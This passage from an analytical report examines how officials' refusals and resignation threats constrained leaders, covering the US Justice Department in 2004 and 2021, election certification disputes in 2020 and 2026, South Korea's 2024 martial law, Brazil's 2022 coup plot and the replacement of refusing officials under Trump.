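The resignation threats also did not protect everyone in the department. At the end of the same meeting, Trump complained about Byung Pak, the US attorney in Atlanta, whom he considered a "Never Trumper", and wanted to dismiss him. His advisers said that Pak was leaving anyway. Pak had planned to stay until Biden's inauguration, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, but he resigned the next day and a replacement took over.

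### How a collective threat works

| | October 1973 | March 2004 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would leave | Richardson, then Ruckelshaus | Comey, Mueller and several others | The department's leaders and its assistant attorneys general |
| Who could sign instead | Bork | Gonzales | Clark |
| When the public found out | The same evening | Years later | Within three weeks |
| What happened to the act | Bork dismissed Cox | The NSA stopped bulk internet collection for 110 days | Nobody sent the letter |

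Nixon, Bush and Trump each had someone else who could sign, so a lack of substitutes for signing cannot explain why Bush and Trump gave way when Nixon did not. But Bush and Trump could not quickly replace a whole group of senior officials. This mattered especially in 2021, because the letter was useful only if people believed that it expressed the Justice Department's judgement. Few legislators could have believed that if the department's leaders had resigned over the letter within two days.

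Richardson and Ruckelshaus had tried to prevent a wave of resignations, while the officials of 2004 and 2021 threatened one. A leader can avoid the damage of a threatened resignation by backing down before the officials leave, but doing so afterwards does not bring them back.

The Justice Department officials were senior enough to deliver their threats to the president in person. Bush said he had not known how serious the dispute was, and Donoghue thought Trump had not known either. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who objected to Robodebt, had no such access to a minister and no comparable threat to make.

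Publicity probably mattered more in 2004 than in 2021. Bush faced an election that November, and Goldsmith recalled fears that mass resignations would start a panic and expose the secret programme. Trump had only 17 days left in office, but that also gave him no time to replace the department's leaders or wait for the scandal to pass.

A group threat is also hard to organise, because each person has to trust that the others will resign. Ashcroft's chief of staff asked Comey and Goldsmith to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with them. After Comey sent the White House his legal conclusions without consulting the solicitor general, Philbin worried that Comey was "too far out there alone". In 2021, by contrast, Trump questioned Donoghue and Engel in front of each other, so each heard the other say he would leave. Milgram's participants rarely continued alone after two peers had refused,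 and Engel probably found it easier to say he would resign once Donoghue had.

These two cases cannot show how often such threats work. A threat that fails usually appears in the record as an ordinary resignation, and one that a leader ignores without consequence may never become public. A threat also has little force against a leader who would be glad to see the officials go, as some of the resignations of 2025 and 2026 suggest.

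## Election officials under pressure in 2020 and 2026

Unlike the officials who threatened to resign in 2004 and 2021, the people who count American votes hold their posts under state law, so the president cannot fire them.

*Certification* makes an election result official. After the polls close, a county or city board compares the reported totals with the records from each polling place, corrects mistakes and signs the result. A state board or officer then combines the local results and signs for the state. Candidates who suspect fraud can ask for a recount or go to court, but the people who certify are not supposed to investigate it themselves. State laws require them to certify and provide safeguards in case someone fails to, according to Karalunas's *How Elections Are Certified in Battleground States* (2024). Certification is therefore unusual among required signatures, because the signer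 has almost no right to withhold it.

The US Constitution leaves the running of elections to the states, within rules that Congress may set, and gives the president no part in it. In many states the chief election official is an elected secretary of state, as Rakich (2026) notes in *Democrats dominated elections for the offices that will oversee the 2028 election*. Other states use appointees or boards with seats for both parties. All of these offices are independent of the president, though a governor, a party or the voters may still be able to remove the holder. Formally, a president can only make requests of these officials. This report still counts it as a refusal when they say no, because the president can use federal prosecutors and a political party to press them.

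### Georgia, Michigan and Arizona in 2020

Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million, and officials counted the ballots three times, once by hand. On 2 January 2021 President Trump called Brad Raffensperger, the state's elected secretary of state and a fellow Republican, and said he wanted to "find 11,780 votes". In the call of about an hour, Trump also told Raffensperger that he was running a big risk by not reporting what Trump called criminal fraud. Raffensperger replied that Trump's figures were wrong, and he did not change the result. Newspapers had a recording by the next day, while Jeffrey Clark was still hoping to send his letter to Georgia's leaders.

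Trump has always described the call as perfect and said he was asking about real fraud. A county prosecutor charged him in 2023, but a judge threw out the count of soliciting Raffensperger to break his oath because it lacked detail, and another prosecutor dropped the whole case in November 2025. On the call, Raffensperger disputed Trump's facts but did not say the request was illegal, so this example belongs in the bottom grade.

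In Michigan the pressure fell on boards with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. On 17 November 2020 the two Republicans on the board for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, voted against certifying the results, then voted to certify after hours of angry public comment. Trump telephoned them that night. The next day they tried to withdraw those votes, but state law gave them no way to do so.

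The state board met six days later and needed three of its four members' votes to certify. The national and state Republican chairwomen had asked it to wait two weeks for an audit of Wayne County. One of its two Republicans, Norman Shinkle, abstained. The other, a lawyer named Aaron Van Langevelde, said that the board had no authority to order an audit and a clear duty to certify, and voted with the Democrats. His case is stronger than Raffensperger's on the scale of unlawfulness because he said at the time that the law did not allow what the party wanted. His party declined to renominate him when his term ended in January.

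Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, has more than half of Arizona's voters. All five members of its board of supervisors, four Republicans and one Democrat, voted to certify the county's results on 20 November 2020, although the state Republican Party's chairwoman had urged them to hold off. The White House switchboard rang the board's chairman, Clint Hickman, on New Year's Eve and again on 3 January. He let both calls go to voicemail and did not ring back.

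The supervisors lost a later dispute over the county's ballots. The Republican majority in the state Senate demanded the ballots for its own review, the supervisors resisted, and in February 2021 a judge ruled that the Senate was entitled to them. The county handed over about 2.1 million ballots. The Senate's contractors reviewed them for months and found a slightly larger lead for Biden than the official one.

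Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of Arizona's House of Representatives, often appears on lists of officials who refused. Trump and his lawyer Rudy Giuliani wanted him to hold a hearing and have the legislature replace Biden's electors. He asked for evidence, got none, and said no. Unlike a canvasser, he was declining to use a political power rather than refusing to carry out an instruction, because nobody can order a speaker to call a vote and no court would have compelled him to. His refusal may have mattered more for that reason, since the scheme needed a legislature and he controlled one chamber of Arizona's. He lost his next primary election.

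### How much depended on these officials?

No single refusal in 2020 decided the presidency. Biden had 36 more electoral votes than he needed. Michigan and Georgia had 16 each and Arizona had 11, so he could have lost any two of these states and still won, but not all three.

Raffensperger also had very little power left to change the result when Trump phoned him. Georgia had already certified twice, and its electors had voted on 14 December. A new total would have contradicted the governor's certificate and the counties' own records. Announcing one would certainly have inflamed Trump's supporters, and Congress might have argued about it for a day or two, but it would have had no obvious legal effect.

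Van Langevelde's vote came earlier, so it could make more difference. If he had abstained too, the board would have failed to certify and the state would have gone to court. Biden led in Michigan by about 154,000 votes, and the law gave the board no discretion, so a judge would almost certainly have ordered it to certify. The danger was that legislators could have used the delay as a reason to choose electors themselves, and they would have had three weeks to do it. His vote removed that risk, which is probably the most that any one election official achieved in 2020.

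The courts also helped a great deal. Because Trump's lawsuits kept failing, an official who wanted to withhold a signature had no ruling to cite. The margins helped as well. A lead of ten thousand votes is narrow, but recounts usually shift only a few hundred. In an election as close as Florida's in 2000, which was decided by 537 votes, decisions about which ballots to accept could have changed the winner, and a dishonest official could have altered the result much more easily.

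### Boards that refused to certify valid results

In the next four years, several county boards used the same independence to hold up results that nobody had shown to be wrong.

| County | What the board did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Otero, New Mexico, June 2022 | Refused to certify a primary because it distrusted the voting machines | The state Supreme Court ordered it to certify, and it did so by 2–1 four days after refusing |
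| Cochise, Arizona, November 2022 | Let the legal deadline pass, citing doubts about whether the machines had proper accreditation | A judge ordered it to certify that day, and it did so three days late |
| Washoe, Nevada, July 2024 | Voted 3–2 against certifying two recounts | The secretary of state asked the state Supreme Court to step in, and the board reversed itself within a week |

In all three cases the outcome was a delay of a few days. Otero commissioner Couy Griffin still voted no after the court's order, saying he was going by his gut feeling. In Cochise, Republican supervisors Tom Crosby and Peggy Judd had blocked certification. Crosby stayed away from the meeting that followed the judge's order, and Judd voted yes. She later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for failing to perform her duty. If the county's votes had not been counted, her party would probably have lost a seat in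 Congress, because Cochise leans Republican.

Boards in three Pennsylvania counties had a better argument. They left undated mail ballots out of their certified results for the 2022 primary until a court ordered them in August to include them. The state's election law required voters to write a date on the envelope, and courts kept disagreeing about that requirement for years. Those counties were much like an official who refuses an order after reading a doubtful statute in good faith.

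The board members in Otero and Cochise would have said they were refusing to take part in something unlawful, as the Southern officials who resisted desegregation had said. They were also just as independent as Van Langevelde. But the law required all of them to certify, and Van Langevelde did. Courts could therefore enforce the duty quickly, without deciding who had won. When a member of Fulton County's board claimed a right to vote against certification, Georgia judge Robert McBurney held in October 2024 that local officials must certify by the deadline and take any suspicion of fraud to prosecutors.

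### Federal demands before the 2026 midterms

On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections, the news site Votebeat published Nissenbaum's *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear* (2026), which reported that election officials had described widespread stress and anxiety in court filings. It also reported that federal agents had come to election offices to press officials to set aside ballots. Some of the filings were sworn statements from California. Francisco Diaz, the registrar of San Benito County, received a letter from Homeland Security officers threatening him with prosecution. He said he had to make an emergency plan for running his office in case he was arrested, according to ABC News' *California election workers describe toll of DOJ threats in court filings* (2026).

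The dispute had begun in May 2025, when the Justice Department started asking states for their full lists of registered voters, including Social Security and driver's licence numbers. It sued states that refused. According to Michigan Public (2026), the department argued that it needed the lists to check whether states were maintaining them as federal law requires. State officials of both parties replied that the federal government had never had this information before. Some states complied, including Texas, which gave the department its full list.

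By the end of October 2026 the department had filed 31 such lawsuits and judges had dismissed 27 of them, according to Pantazi's *Judge blocks DOJ from threatening election workers before midterms* (2026). Some of those judges were Trump appointees. One of them, Hala Jarbou, dismissed the Michigan case in February because the laws the department cited did not require the state to disclose the records, AP (2026) reported. Another dismissed the case against Maine.

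In July the department warned officials in all 50 states that they could face criminal charges for knowingly letting noncitizens vote. It then concentrated on California. On 15 October it asked a judge to stop the state counting mail ballots from about 20,000 registered voters it suspected of being noncitizens. On 23 October it wrote to county registrars, telling them to set those ballots aside and supply personal details within 48 hours.

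*California election officials frustrated, rattled by DOJ demand to sequester 'noncitizen' ballots* (Riddle, 2026) describes how the registrars responded. Two uniformed Homeland Security officers brought Napa County's letter, which listed 42 of the county's roughly 86,000 registered voters. The registrar, John Tuteur, said his office was "not changing anything we're doing" and kept counting. Kim Grady in rural Amador County, whose letter named four people, waited for guidance from the state. Kristin Connelly in Contra Costa County expected the accusation to prove false, like Trump's claim that there were 1,500 noncitizens on Nevada's rolls, where the number turned out to be zero.

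The administration said that it was enforcing the ban on noncitizen voting. Kiersten Pels, a Justice Department spokeswoman, said the department was not asking anyone to cancel registrations and wanted only to work with the counties on a secure election. Bill Essayli, the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, argued that even a few illegal votes could dilute lawful ones. He also said that an official who knowingly processed a noncitizen's ballot risked prosecution. The department had just charged 28 people from its California list with registering illegally, and it accused some of them of voting as well.

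But 28 is a very small part of 20,000, and the list was unreliable. Los Angeles County checked 200 people on it and found that nearly 4 in 10 were born in the United States. More than 70% of the 200 had never voted, and over 40% had registrations that were already cancelled. An official who obeyed would have set aside mostly lawful ballots.

### What the courts ruled and what happened

A federal appeals court dismissed the department's request for an order on the California ballots on 26 October and rejected a second request on 30 October. In the later ruling, the judges warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on the entire system" if they granted the request. Hutzler reports in *Appeals court again rejects DOJ’s bid to block some California ballots* that the majority relied on the constitutional clause that leaves elections to the states.

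Also on 30 October, in a lawsuit by civil rights groups and unions, Judge Trina Thompson barred the government from threatening election workers who kept processing registered voters' ballots. She found that senior officials had probably violated the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidation, and wrote of "unlawful demands". Her order lasted only until 16 November, so the California demands are in the top grade only provisionally.

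The government kept threatening election officials after a federal judge in California told it to stop. Within two days of the judge's order, Trent McCotter, the acting deputy attorney general, signed letters that apparently went to every state, warning of up to a year in prison for failing to preserve election records, according to Huseman's *Days before midterms, DOJ sends another warning of criminal prosecution* (2026). Federal law does require officials to keep those records for 22 months, so they had no reason to refuse the instruction, though they had good reason to note its timing.

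The government won some rulings too. In Boston, Judge Indira Talwani lifted her order against Trump's restrictions on mail voting because the Supreme Court had found a similar order premature. She still called the policy "likely unconstitutional", PBS reported. A judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the use of a federal database for checking voters' citizenship, but a judge in Florida let Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana use it under an earlier settlement, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

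Voting on 3 November 2026 had few problems beyond the usual ones (Huseman, *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trump said that Republicans would have won by a landslide had he been on the ballot, but that he was "absolutely willing to accept" the results (Axios, *Trump says GOP lost because he wasn't on ballot*, 2026). By 24 November, every county in Pennsylvania, where some boards had resisted certifying results in 2022, had certified (Wilkie, *Midterms are officially over as Pennsylvania certifies results*, 2026).

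The registrars deserve some credit for the outcome in California. Tuteur and others went on counting for a week before Thompson's order protected them, even as they faced a criminal investigation and grand jury subpoenas. If they had given in on 23 October, the ballots would already have been in separate boxes when the judges ruled. But this does not show that officials made Trump accept his party's defeat. He had lost both houses, and a dispute over a few thousand ballots in California would not have changed that. Nobody has yet seen whether these officials, or the courts, would withstand the pressure if control of Congress depended on one county.

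### What an independent office adds

When James Comey refused to certify the surveillance programme in 2004, the White House got another signature within a day. Trump could not get around officials in Georgia or Michigan so quickly. He needed Georgia's voters to replace Raffensperger, the secretary of state, and the challenger he backed in the 2022 Republican primary lost. Michigan's Republicans replaced Van Langevelde two months after he voted to certify the result. Because these officials were independent of Trump, the 2020 refusals held for the few weeks until the election's fixed deadlines had passed.

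When a state refused to hand over its voter roll, the Justice Department had to persuade a judge to order it, and mostly failed. The department behind Robodebt, by contrast, could keep sending letters until someone sued. Election officials also have their own lawyers or can call on the state's, whereas a Slovenian clerk in 1992 had only the ministry's reading of the law. By September 2026, Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, was preparing court papers with the names and place left blank (Votebeat, *Election officials across the country prepare to fight potential Trump administration intervention*, 2026).

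The protection has limits. A leader who cannot dismiss an official can still threaten prosecution, which is much more frightening, and several California registrars feared that their staff and volunteers would quit. He can also act without the official's agreement. In January 2026, FBI agents used a search warrant to take Fulton County's ballots from the 2020 election, which required no county official's consent. Legislatures can also reduce an office's powers, as Georgia's did in 2021 when it removed the secretary of state as chair of the State Election Board.

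Whether independent officials use this freedom depends on the person and largely on party. All the states that the Justice Department had sued by January 2026 had Democratic leaders or had voted against Trump in 2020. Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana had Republican leaders and wanted the federal database. Refusing a president of the other party is easier and often popular, so the Republicans who refused in 2020 are better evidence that independence supports refusal. But there were few of them, and Shinkle and the two Wayne County canvassers held the same kind of office as Van Langevelde and responded differently.

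Independent officials can also defy the law itself. Besides the boards in Otero and Cochise, a California county sheriff opened an investigation into more than half a million ballots from 2025, and the state's Supreme Court ordered him to pause it, according to States United, a group that supports state election officials. Courts could correct these officials within days or weeks because the duties were clear and the judges were willing to act. Without such courts, the independence that let Van Langevelde follow his reading of the statute would also have let Griffin's decision stand, though he based it on a gut feeling.

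## Soldiers and security officials in South Korea in 2024 and Brazil in 2022

A president who cannot get his way through legislatures, courts or election boards may try to coerce them. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) defines a *self-coup* as a chief executive's attempt to keep or expand power by interfering with another branch of government or shutting it down. A president usually needs soldiers or police for this. Courts in South Korea and Brazil have questioned generals about two recent attempts, so the record covers both people who obeyed and people who refused.

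### The night of 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in South Korea's National Assembly, which had impeached several of his officials and was trying to cut his budget. He declared martial law on television, and a military proclamation then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Under the constitution, a majority of all 300 members can lift martial law, so at least 151 had to reach the chamber and vote to end it.

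The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* gives the time of the declaration. Most of the other times come from testimony and court findings, and several are approximate.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:50 | Police close the Assembly's gates, and an army colonel holds up clearance for the special forces' helicopters |
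| 22:53 | Yoon telephones the deputy head of the intelligence service |
| 23:06 | Police begin letting lawmakers in |
| 23:31 | Army headquarters clears the helicopters |
| 23:37 | Police shut lawmakers out again |
| 23:48 | The first helicopters land at the Assembly |
| 00:30 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 00:48 | The speaker opens the session |
| 01:00 | 190 lawmakers vote unanimously to end martial law |
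| 04:30 | Yoon lifts it |

The police mostly obeyed. Their national chief, Cho Ji-ho, and the head of the Seoul force had met Yoon earlier that evening and knew of his plan. Officers let lawmakers through for half an hour because they had found no legal basis for keeping them out, then closed the gates again when the proclamation gave them one. Many lawmakers got in during that half hour, and others climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. Assembly staff piled furniture against the doors, and crowds outside blocked army vehicles.

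Colonel Kim Moon-sang, operations chief of the command that guards Seoul, held up the helicopters. Flights over the centre of the capital need the command's clearance, and he withheld it because nobody would tell him what the flights were for. His superiors overrode him after about 40 minutes. Without that delay, soldiers could have landed just as the police began letting lawmakers in. His refusal may have been the most important thing any officer did that night, but he was applying an airspace rule and had not judged the mission unlawful.

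Cho Sung-hyun, another colonel in the same command, came closer to refusal. He told the Constitutional Court that his commander, Lee Jin-woo, had ordered him to go into the Assembly and bring out the lawmakers. A few minutes after the order, he told Lee that his unit could not do this and asked him to discuss it with the special forces. He also told soldiers heading there to stop before they crossed the river.

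The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon phoned him, said there was no quorum yet, and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he had kept his men from using force, but one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak had passed the order on. Prosecutors later charged Kwak, so he had reason to stress his restraint. In any case, his soldiers never entered the chamber.

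Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the intelligence service, said that Yoon had called and told him to round people up and to help the military's counterintelligence command. Yoon said the call had concerned spies. After the call, the head of the command, Yeo In-hyung, read Hong a list of politicians and others to locate. Hong told his own director about the plan but did nothing else with the list, and he lost his job within days. Yeo's command also sent officers to seize the election commission's servers, but the command's lawyers objected, and the officers waited nearby or turned back.

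### How much the soldiers' passivity mattered

In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). In its ruling, printed in English as Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, the court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. It reasoned that the failure of martial law therefore did not make Yoon's conduct less serious, since Yoon himself had not held back.

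Most of this passivity slowed the operation without amounting to refusal, and it did not always come from conscience. Some soldiers had left their bases thinking they were responding to North Korea, and many had no clear instructions when they arrived. Martial law also raised the penalty for a soldier who disobeys a legitimate order from at most three years in prison to between one and seven.

Yoon's defence also relies on the soldiers' restraint. He maintains that martial law was a warning to the opposition, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026), and he has pointed out that the soldiers were few and hurt nobody. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, testified that he had wanted to bring out *yowon* (agents, meaning the soldiers) and that witnesses had misheard this as *uiwon* (lawmakers). Soldiers may do little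 because they are stalling or because their orders were mild. In this case, several officers independently described orders to remove lawmakers. OPB's *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law* (2025) reports that the Constitutional Court rejected Yoon's claim that he had sent the troops to "maintain order".

GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, gives the soldiers less credit. It argues that Yoon had loyalists in crucial commands and failed only because the opposition parties and civil society resisted so quickly. Members of Yoon's own party also broke ranks, casting 18 of the 190 votes to end martial law. Both the lawmakers and the slow soldiers seem to have been necessary. Soldiers were inside the building for about half an hour before the vote, so a determined unit could probably have reached the chamber in time. But if the lawmakers had stayed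 at home, there would have been no vote to end martial law, however slowly the soldiers moved.

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It found that he had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest politicians, and it also convicted Kim Yong-hyun and Cho Ji-ho. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon for denying his ministers their right to deliberate before the declaration, falsifying the proclamation to hide this, and using his security staff to resist arrest (Kim Tong-hyung, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). The orders of 3 December therefore belong in the top grade of unlawful orders, though the insurrection verdict is not yet final. The ruling on Yoon's appeal is due on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in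 Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

The same armed forces complied in another case, when they flew drones into North Korea in October 2024. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun to 23 years each and Yeo to 10 for the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court found that they had meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. Yoon's side had called the flights a legitimate response to the balloons of rubbish the North was sending over. To the drone crews, the order would have looked like an ordinary secret mission against an enemy, whereas the soldiers in Seoul faced their own parliament and a crowd filming them.

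### Brazil's commanders and the draft decree

President Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on 30 October 2022. On 7 December he discussed a draft decree at his residence with the army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, the navy commander, Almir Garnier, and the defence minister, Paulo Sérgio Nogueira. A week later Nogueira showed a version to all three service commanders. According to the prosecution, the decree would have imposed emergency rule and overridden the election result, and one draft provided for the arrest of Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge who headed the electoral court.

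Freire Gomes testified in May 2025 that he had told Bolsonaro that the army would not take part and that Bolsonaro could face legal consequences. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, testified that he had asked Nogueira whether the document meant Lula would not take office. When Nogueira did not answer, Baptista Júnior refused to accept the document and left the room. He also said that Freire Gomes had told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if Bolsonaro went ahead, which Freire Gomes denied. Both men said that Garnier had placed himself or his forces at Bolsonaro's disposal, but Freire Gomes was less sure in court what Garnier had meant. Garnier denied making such an offer.

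According to this testimony, Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior both refused openly, and Bolsonaro never signed the decree. In a police statement quoted in Jornal do Tocantins' *Ex-comandantes reforçam suspeitas e implicam Bolsonaro em investigação de trama golpista*, Baptista Júnior said the coup would possibly have gone ahead if Freire Gomes had agreed. That is one colleague's guess, but Bolsonaro's allies evidently also thought Freire Gomes's consent mattered. Army officers circulated a letter to press him to join the coup, and Moraes later said Bolsonaro had known about it, according to Itabira Online.

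On 11 September 2025 a five-judge panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro, Garnier, Nogueira and five others, with only Luiz Fux dissenting. It sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison and Garnier to 24 years. Moraes explained in a November decision (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2025) that a further appeal would have required two votes to acquit. Bolsonaro had only Fux's.

Bolsonaro testified that after the electoral court rejected his party's complaint about voting machines, he discussed only options the constitution allowed and then dropped the subject. His lawyers argued that talking about a decree was at most preparation, which Brazilian law does not punish, and that he had given up any plan voluntarily. If he had, the commanders' refusals would deserve little credit. But he and his minister took the proposal to the commanders twice in eight days, which suggests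 that they wanted the commanders' support and stopped because they did not get it.

The plan faced other obstacles too. Foreign governments and the speaker of Brazil's lower house had quickly recognised Lula's victory, and Bolsonaro had only a few weeks left in office, which gave him little time to find a more willing army commander. The *Timeline of the 2022–2023 Brazilian coup plot* shows that he had already replaced the defence minister and all three service commanders in 2021. The two men who refused him were his own later appointments.

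The commanders refused but did not make the proposal public or report it to prosecutors. Johnnie Walters had also refused and kept quiet, locking Nixon's list of enemies in his safe. The army had allowed Bolsonaro's supporters to camp outside its headquarters in Brasília. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, many of them joined the crowd that stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

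### How often self-coups succeed

The failures in South Korea and Brazil may not be typical of self-coups. Counts of self-coups differ widely because researchers define the term differently. Political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing about Yoon's attempt in Asia Times in December 2024, include illegal interference in elections and attacks on opposition parties. Zhu, in *Coups and autocoups*, counts attempts by leaders to extend their time in office. Most of these changed the rules on terms and re-election, often through legal procedures. Pion-Berlin and colleagues use the narrowest definition.

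| Source | Which attempts | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups in presidential democracies | 7 | 2 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups in dictatorships | 21 | 18 |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 | 46 | More than four in five |
| Zhu | Extensions of a leader's time in office, 1945–2023 | 83 | 64 |

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 and points out discrepancies among the existing datasets. The two-in-seven figure is the closest match for an elected president who openly uses force against another branch, but seven cases is a tiny sample. Zhu's figures also suggest that success depends heavily on the method. All ten attempts to remove term limits succeeded, while leaders who refused to accept an election defeat, as Bolsonaro did, failed in all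 three cases in Zhu's table (the text says one of four succeeded).

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military backing separates successful self-coups from failed ones. In the democracies they compared, every successful self-coup had military backing, and the only failed one that had it was El Salvador's in 2020. President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with soldiers to demand approval of a loan, then backed down after a Supreme Court ruling. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* finds the same contrast between Peru in 1992, where the army helped the president close Congress, and Guatemala in 1993, where the army refused to help.

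A leader can lack military backing without anyone having refused an order. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count the United States in 2021 as a failed attempt without military support, but found no direct order from Trump to the armed forces to help the crowd at the Capitol. In Ecuador in 2005, the army abandoned the president only after Congress had voted to remove him. In Gambia, troops from neighbouring countries forced out the president who had rejected his election defeat. Commanders may desert a leader because he is already losing, in which case their refusal is partly a result of his failure. Chin and Wright also give weight to defections by party leaders, and say that open military support is not always decisive.

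The success rates probably miss some of the most effective refusals, because an episode may never count as an attempt if commanders refuse before the president acts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* classes 281 of its 1,161 coup events as conspiracies, a separate category from attempts. According to its version notes, it moved a Brazilian case, apparently this one, from attempts to conspiracies. A leader's chance of success is therefore higher once he has begun than when he first asks the generals.

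### Soldiers compared with civil servants

A self-coup depends on a few commanders obeying within a few hours. If one of them refuses, thousands of soldiers may stay in barracks, and the president has no time to replace them. Robodebt, by contrast, did not depend on any particular compliance officer. The soldiers in Seoul could also see the people they were supposed to remove. Seeing the victim lowered obedience in Milgram's laboratory, and office workers rarely see the people their work affects. The military cases are therefore better evidence about sudden, public uses of force than about unlawful administration.

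Civilian officials in South Korea also received orders that night. The justice ministry's inspector general, Ryu Hyuk, walked out of an emergency meeting and resigned, saying he would not follow any instruction related to martial law. His protest had no visible effect on the ministry. According to prosecutors, the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, phoned the head of the fire service about cutting off power and water to several news organisations. The fire service never cut them off, but martial law ended a few hours later, so nobody knows whether it would have done so if martial law had lasted longer.

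In Brazil, some of the most useful compliance came from police whose work looked routine. On the day of the run-off, highway police stopped buses in the north-east, where Lula was strongest. The force's head, Silvinei Vasques, said the stops were ordinary safety checks. The federal prosecution service, the MPF, accused him and two others of using the police to keep Bolsonaro in power, and the Supreme Court convicted him in December 2025. A highway officer inspecting a bus's tyres had much less reason to suspect a coup than Freire Gomes did when he saw the decree.

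## What happens when the refusing official is replaced

Freire Gomes's refusal worked partly because Bolsonaro had only weeks left to find another army commander. Most leaders have more time. To see how much this helps them, suppose each official would comply with an unlawful order with probability 0.65, the share of participants who went to 450 volts in Milgram's 1963 study. If an act needs five officials to agree, it goes through with probability 0.65⁵, or about 12%. If it needs one signature and the leader can try three people in turn, it fails only when all three refuse, which has probability 0.35³, or about 4%, so it goes through about 96% of the time.

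Replacing officials who refuse also removes most of the protection of requiring many signatures. A leader who needs five signatures but can try three people for each succeeds about 80% of the time.

These figures assume that officials decide independently, but real officials don't. People who have seen a colleague refuse are more likely to refuse themselves, so the chance of three refusals in a row is higher than 4%. If everyone in an office would make the same choice, the act goes through 65% of the time, no matter how many people the leader needs or tries. But a leader does not pick a replacement at random. If he can find one who is 95% likely to comply, he will succeed within two attempts about 98% of the time.

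The table covers seven cases from Donald Trump's two administrations. It shows the time from the refusal, or the closest thing to one, until someone else took over.

| Official and order | Time to replacement | Was the act done? | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally Yates, January 2017: defend the travel ban | Hours | Yes | Judges blocked early versions, and the Supreme Court upheld the third |
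| Mark Sandy, July 2019: hold back aid to Ukraine | 5 days | Yes, until September | No ruling, but Congress's auditors found the hold illegal |
| Danielle Sassoon and others, February 2025: drop the Eric Adams case | 2 days | Yes | A judge dismissed the case, but permanently, which the department had not wanted |
| Brian Driscoll, early 2025: dismiss FBI agents | 3 weeks | Partly, over many months | No ruling on the order, but Driscoll sued over his own dismissal |
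| Tax officials, February 2025: give addresses to immigration enforcement | About 6 weeks | Yes, from August | Judges left the agreement in place but found most of the sharing illegal |
| Erik Siebert, September 2025: charge James Comey and Letitia James | 3 days | Yes | A judge dismissed both cases, and the government appealed |
| John Eisenberg, November 2026: no known order | Not known | Not known | No case |

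### Yates, Sandy and the Adams prosecutors

On Friday 27 January 2017, a week after taking office, Trump barred travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days. On Monday Yates, the acting attorney general, who had stayed on from the Obama administration, told the Justice Department not to defend the ban in court, writing that she was not convinced it was lawful. Trump dismissed her that night. The White House said she had betrayed the department by refusing to enforce a legal order that its Office of Legal Counsel had approved. Her replacement, Dana Boente, withdrew her instruction within hours.

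Yates's refusal would not have ended the ban even if she had stayed, because her instructions applied only to government lawyers and not to border officers. A judge in Seattle suspended the ban on 3 February in a lawsuit brought by two states. Trump then rewrote it twice, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version 5–4 in June 2018. President Biden revoked that version in 2021. In June 2025 Trump issued a new ban that fully restricted entry by nationals of 12 countries.

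Mark Sandy, the career official at the Office of Management and Budget who signed the documents releasing defence money to the Pentagon, raised objections but did not refuse. In July 2019 Trump wanted to hold back $250 million of military aid for Ukraine. Sandy asked whether this would break the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has voted. After talking to the office's lawyers, he signed the first hold on 25 July. Five days later, a political appointee, Michael Duffey, took over the authority to sign and then extended the hold. Sandy testified that he was told Duffey wanted to be more involved in daily operations. Sandy knew of no earlier political appointee who had taken over that task.

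Trump released the aid on 11 September, two days after House committees opened an inquiry. He said he had been worried about corruption in Ukraine and wanted European countries to pay more. The budget office said it had paused the aid to check that the spending fitted his policy. In January 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that the hold was illegal. That finding puts the hold in the top grade of unlawful orders.

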